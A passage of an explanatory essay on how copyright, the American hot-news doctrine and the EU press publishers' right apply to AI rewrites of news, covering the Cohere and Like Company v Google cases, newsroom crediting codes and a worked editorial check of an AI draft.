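English law is similar. In a 1990 case, the Daily Express and Today had each taken quotations from the other's exclusive interview. The judge held that copyright covered the quotations as the reporters had recorded them, but said he would hesitate a long time before finding that a newspaper infringes by retelling a rival's story in different words. British outlets may also use another outlet's text to report current events if the use is fair and they acknowledge the source. This exception does not cover photographs.

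A rewritten article can still infringe copyright. Comline, a business information service, sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles, and in 1999 a US appeals court found that 20 of the 22 abstracts in dispute infringed the copyright of the business daily Nikkei. Although translation had changed every word, the abstracts followed the articles too closely. The News/Media Alliance (2024), an American publishers' trade group, has compiled rulings that summaries and paraphrases of non-fiction infringed copyright. The compilation shows that such claims can succeed, but it doesn't show how often they do, because a trade group has little reason to list the cases that publishers lost.

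### Hot news in American law

American courts once gave news agencies some protection for the facts they reported. During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS) from their telegraph lines. INS took war news from the Associated Press's (AP's) bulletin boards and from early editions of East Coast newspapers, then wired it west, where its customers could sometimes publish it before AP's customers did. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court held that news was "quasi property" between competitors and that INS could not sell AP's reports while they were still fresh. The protection covered rewritten reports as well as copied ones, but the Court did not object to using a rival's story as a tip for one's own investigation, a distinction close to the one between ripping and matching.

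The opinions of two justices who disagreed with the majority's reasoning are still relevant to AI. Louis Brandeis thought that published facts should be free for anyone to use, and that only a legislature could properly set limits. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought INS's wrong was giving a false impression of who had gathered the news. He would have barred INS from using AP's news for some hours unless it credited AP.

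The 1918 ruling lost its force as federal law in 1938, when the Supreme Court ended general federal common law in another case. Some states, notably New York, kept the doctrine, but the Copyright Act of 1976 overrides state rights that amount to copyright under another name. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a federal appeals court considered what could survive. Motorola sold a pager that showed basketball scores during games. The court described a hot news claim as one in which:

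1. the plaintiff gathers information at a cost;
2. the information is time-sensitive;
3. the defendant's use of it is free-riding;
4. the two compete directly;
5. such free-riding would so reduce the incentive to gather the information that its existence or quality would be substantially threatened.

The NBA lost, largely because Motorola's partner paid its own people to follow the games and enter the scores.

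*Barclays v. Theflyonthewall* (2011) narrowed the doctrine further. A financial news site published banks' stock recommendations before the banks' brokers had finished calling clients. A lower court ordered the site to wait, in some cases until half an hour after the stock market opened. The appeals court reversed the order, reasoning that the banks had made news by issuing recommendations and the site had reported that news, naming the bank each time. INS, by contrast, had sold facts gathered by AP as its own.

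An outlet like the Courier is more like AP than like a bank, because it gathered facts about others. If it were in New York, it could easily show the cost, the urgency and the free-riding. Direct competition would be harder to show, since a small-town daily and a national site may sell to different readers and advertisers. The fifth condition would be even harder to show, because nobody has measured how much reporting is lost to AI rewriting.

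The nearest precedent, from before Barclays, is AP's lawsuit against All Headline News. AP said the company had no reporters and paid writers to find AP stories online and rewrite or copy them. In 2009 a New York judge allowed AP's hot news claim to proceed, but the companies settled, so no final ruling establishes whether a modern rewriting desk breaks this law. If the Courier were real, it would be in Britain, where courts recognise no general claim for unfair competition.

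### The European press publishers' right

Since 2019 an EU directive has given press publishers a right separate from the copyright in individual articles. Under Article 15, an online service needs the publisher's permission to reproduce a press publication or make it available to the public. The right lasts two years from the January after publication. It does not cover facts, links, private or non-commercial use by individuals, or "individual words or very short extracts". The directive sets no word limit for a very short extract.

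Ordinary copyright law also does not settle how long an extract must be to infringe. In a case about a Danish media-monitoring firm, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that even eleven words can be a reproduction if they reflect originality (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An extract can therefore infringe copyright even if it is too short for the French researchers' program to count as copied.

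The right can apply even when the original is free to read. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court before it rules, examined Belgium's version of the law. In his view, a service that reuses an article already online performs a separate act that needs the publisher's permission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He also said the publisher must remain free to refuse or to allow the use without payment.

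A rival newspaper's website may count as an online service, although lawmakers had news aggregators and monitoring services in mind. In *Papasavvas* (2014), a defamation case against a Cypriot newspaper, the Court of Justice held that the EU's definition covers online information services funded by advertising. A French newspaper could therefore argue that a competitor's website had infringed its right. Whether a rewrite infringes depends on how much of the original's expression remains, which is now the central question in the AI cases.

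### AI summaries in an American court

In February 2025, 14 publishers, including the Guardian, the Atlantic and Forbes, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). Cohere's models can search the web and use the results in their answers. The publishers object to Cohere copying their articles for training, reproducing them word for word in answers, and producing what the publishers call "substitutive summaries", which a reader might use instead of the article.

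Cohere asked the judge, Colleen McMahon, to dismiss the claim about summaries, among others. It argued that its software put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. She agreed that facts are free to use and compared only the original elements of the publishers' presentation, according to *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The publishers alleged that the summaries went beyond facts and imitated articles' organisation, style and even punctuation. McMahon declined to set a minimum amount that a summary must copy before a claim can proceed.

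The ruling gives publishers limited support, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to infringement. McMahon relied on 75 examples, of which 50 allegedly contained verbatim copying and 25 a mix of verbatim copying and close paraphrase. None was a summary that shared only facts with its source. The publishers' investigators had produced the examples, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, argues that answers given to ordinary users would be stronger evidence later in the case.

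The court has not yet ruled on the merits of the case against Cohere. Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide without a trial, are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* say news organisations suing over AI training must show either that chatbots use their prose or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism.

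### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice began with an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton in Hungary. The article's publisher, Like Company, sued Google over answers that its chatbot, now called Gemini, gave in 2023 and 2024. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether such answers infringe the press publishers' right. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the hearing to March 2026 and lists no judgment. Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November, and the judges, who do not have to follow it, are now deliberating.

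Szpunar distinguishes facts from the form in which a publisher expresses them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), the right protects the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news. Whether a chatbot infringes the reproduction right would depend on whether it reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and on whether its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

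*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly consent to chatbots using them. He also says that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful. But he thinks Like Company's example probably fails the test. Gemini's summary gave the dimensions of a special dolphin pool and described critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Such inventions can harm a publisher's reputation, but it is hard to call them copies of its work.

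The proposed test could be difficult to apply. An AI answer may replace the original article for a reader either because it tells the story the same way, which could infringe copyright, or because it gives all the facts, which should not. Separating the two in a 300-word news report would take some care, since there are few ways to state a plain fact like "The mayor resigned on Monday." According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, proposed no comparable test and urged the court to avoid broad conclusions from an uncertain set of facts.

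### What the AI cases mean for a newsroom

The Cohere and Google cases involve AI companies and don't settle what a newsroom may publish. But a court could apply much of the same reasoning to the national site's AI rewrite of the Courier's story.

Responsibility would be simpler to establish for a newsroom than for an AI company. An AI company can argue that a user caused the copying, or that investigators provoked it with unusual prompts. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the copying is inherent in its business or if it has not taken credible steps to prevent it. A newsroom chooses to publish the rewrite, so it would have trouble blaming the AI company, and the published article is the evidence. A writer who did not know that the tool had used the Courier's article would not be excused either, because copyright infringement generally does not require intent.

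The court would then set aside the facts and compare what remains. If the AI rewrite opens with the same scene as the Courier's article, presents the evidence in the same order and keeps a striking description of the mayor, replacing "resigned" with "stepped down" would not remove those similarities. The risk of infringement would be lower if the draft took only the facts of the payment, the audit and the resignation and arranged them in a new order. Combining several articles could also make the draft less similar to any one of them, but would not excuse copying a paragraph from one.

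If the writer used a tool to get past a paywall, Szpunar's reasoning suggests a possible infringement regardless of what her draft contains. A newsroom might also have a defence that an AI company lacks, or the reverse. A British outlet could rely on the exception for reporting current events if it credited the Courier and took no more than was fair. American courts weigh several factors under fair use, including the effect on the original's market, and a credit alone does not make copying fair.

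A careful AI rewrite is probably lawful, while a careless one may not be. Telling the LLM to change the wording and structure lowers the legal risk, but also makes it harder for readers and researchers to trace the story to its source. A newsroom can therefore stay within the law and still take credit for someone else's work. Editorial codes address that problem more directly than the law does.

### What newsroom codes require

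The New York Times' guidelines on integrity state: "When we use facts gathered by any other organization, we attribute them." The paper prefers to do its own reporting when time and distance permit. Its reporters need not attribute facts they have verified themselves, but they should still credit an exclusive to the outlet that broke it, "as a matter of courtesy and candor". This policy is stricter than the practice of the Canadian newsrooms that often drop the credit after matching a story.

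The Guardian's editorial guidelines require credit as part of their rule against plagiarism, which says that material from another organisation "should be acknowledged, including quotes taken from other newspaper articles". The rule covers rewrites and borrowed quotations, but gives less guidance than the Times does on stories the Guardian has independently confirmed.

The 2023 Standards Code of Impress, a British press regulator, requires members to "take all reasonable steps to identify and credit the originator" of third-party content. Members must also correct a missing credit promptly and prominently, and take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. Larger British publishers, including Reach, belong to a different regulator, IPSO. The 2021 version of the Editors' Code, which IPSO enforces, required accuracy, but none of its 16 clauses dealt with plagiarism or crediting rivals.

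The Times' 2024 AI principles call for telling readers how its work was made and, where it uses generative AI substantially, explaining how human oversight reduces the risks. The Guardian said in 2023 that it would include significant AI-generated elements only for a specific benefit and with a senior editor's permission, adding, "We will be open with our readers when we do this." The Impress code asks for human editorial oversight to reduce the risk of publishing false AI-made content. "Substantial" and "significant" leave room for judgement. An article that an LLM drafted from start to finish should qualify, but an editor could argue about one that a reporter has half rewritten.

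The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility, so most conventional newsrooms could avoid labelling their articles. Newsrooms' own rules therefore matter more, but few of the flagged American articles carried any notice of AI use.

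Those codes can now become evidence. A judge in the Cohere case ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. Advance Local Media's *Publishers’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025) shows that the plaintiffs include the publisher of the Plain Dealer. That paper has AI draft articles from its own reporters' notes, which is different from summarising someone else's journalism. But a publisher whose staff used AI to summarise other outlets' journalism would find it awkward to condemn Cohere for doing the same.

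### Checking an AI draft of a rival's exclusive

At half past seven on Monday evening, an editor at the national site receives an AI draft based on the Courier's story. The draft begins, "Harwick's mayor, 58, stood down on Monday after an audit found fraud in payments to a relative's company." It quotes the council leader saying the payments "should not have been authorised". The editor could make four checks, in this order.

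1. Trace each fact to its origin. The editor asks for the prompt and the pages the AI tool used, then finds the source of every statement. The age and the word "fraud" have none, so she deletes them. The tool also cites a radio station, but the station took its report from the Courier. This check catches hallucinations and the mistake of counting one source twice.
2. Confirm each fact or credit it. The council's press office confirms the resignation, which the site can now report for itself. Only the Courier has the audit, so the draft must say so near the top, with a link. This check catches missing attribution, and a phone call may reveal an error in the Courier's story.
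3. Compare the draft with the source. Side by side, the two articles make the same points in the same order, and the council leader's words in the Courier were "should never have been approved". The editor restores the quotation, credits it and reorganises the story. This check catches altered quotations and copied expression, such as the lines from a Guardian review that reached the New York Times.
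4. Restore dropped names and figures. The draft omits the £340,000 and the name of the paving firm, and turns the mayor's brother-in-law into "a relative". The editor puts these back and applies the second check to them. This catches information loss like that in the Danish comparison.

Under English libel law, an outlet that repeats a damaging allegation is generally as liable as if it had made the allegation itself, even if it credits the source. An editor who cannot confirm the payment to the brother-in-law therefore needs legal advice before naming him.

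Such checks could use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose the phone calls take ten minutes and the other three checks take five minutes each, so that an article rewritten by AI takes 25 minutes. A writer takes half an hour, with twenty minutes to rewrite the article by hand and ten for the same phone calls. She does much of the tracing and comparing as she reads and writes. On these figures, AI saves five minutes per story instead of twenty.

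The objection is therefore largely right for short rewrites of a single article. At 25 minutes each, one person could finish 19 stories in an eight-hour day, far fewer than Quartz published in a day under one writer's name. Software could speed up the comparison and list missing names, but it could not shorten the phone calls. A newsroom that needs dozens of stories a day from each writer will have to skip some checks, and the phone call is the easiest to skip because the draft looks finished without it.
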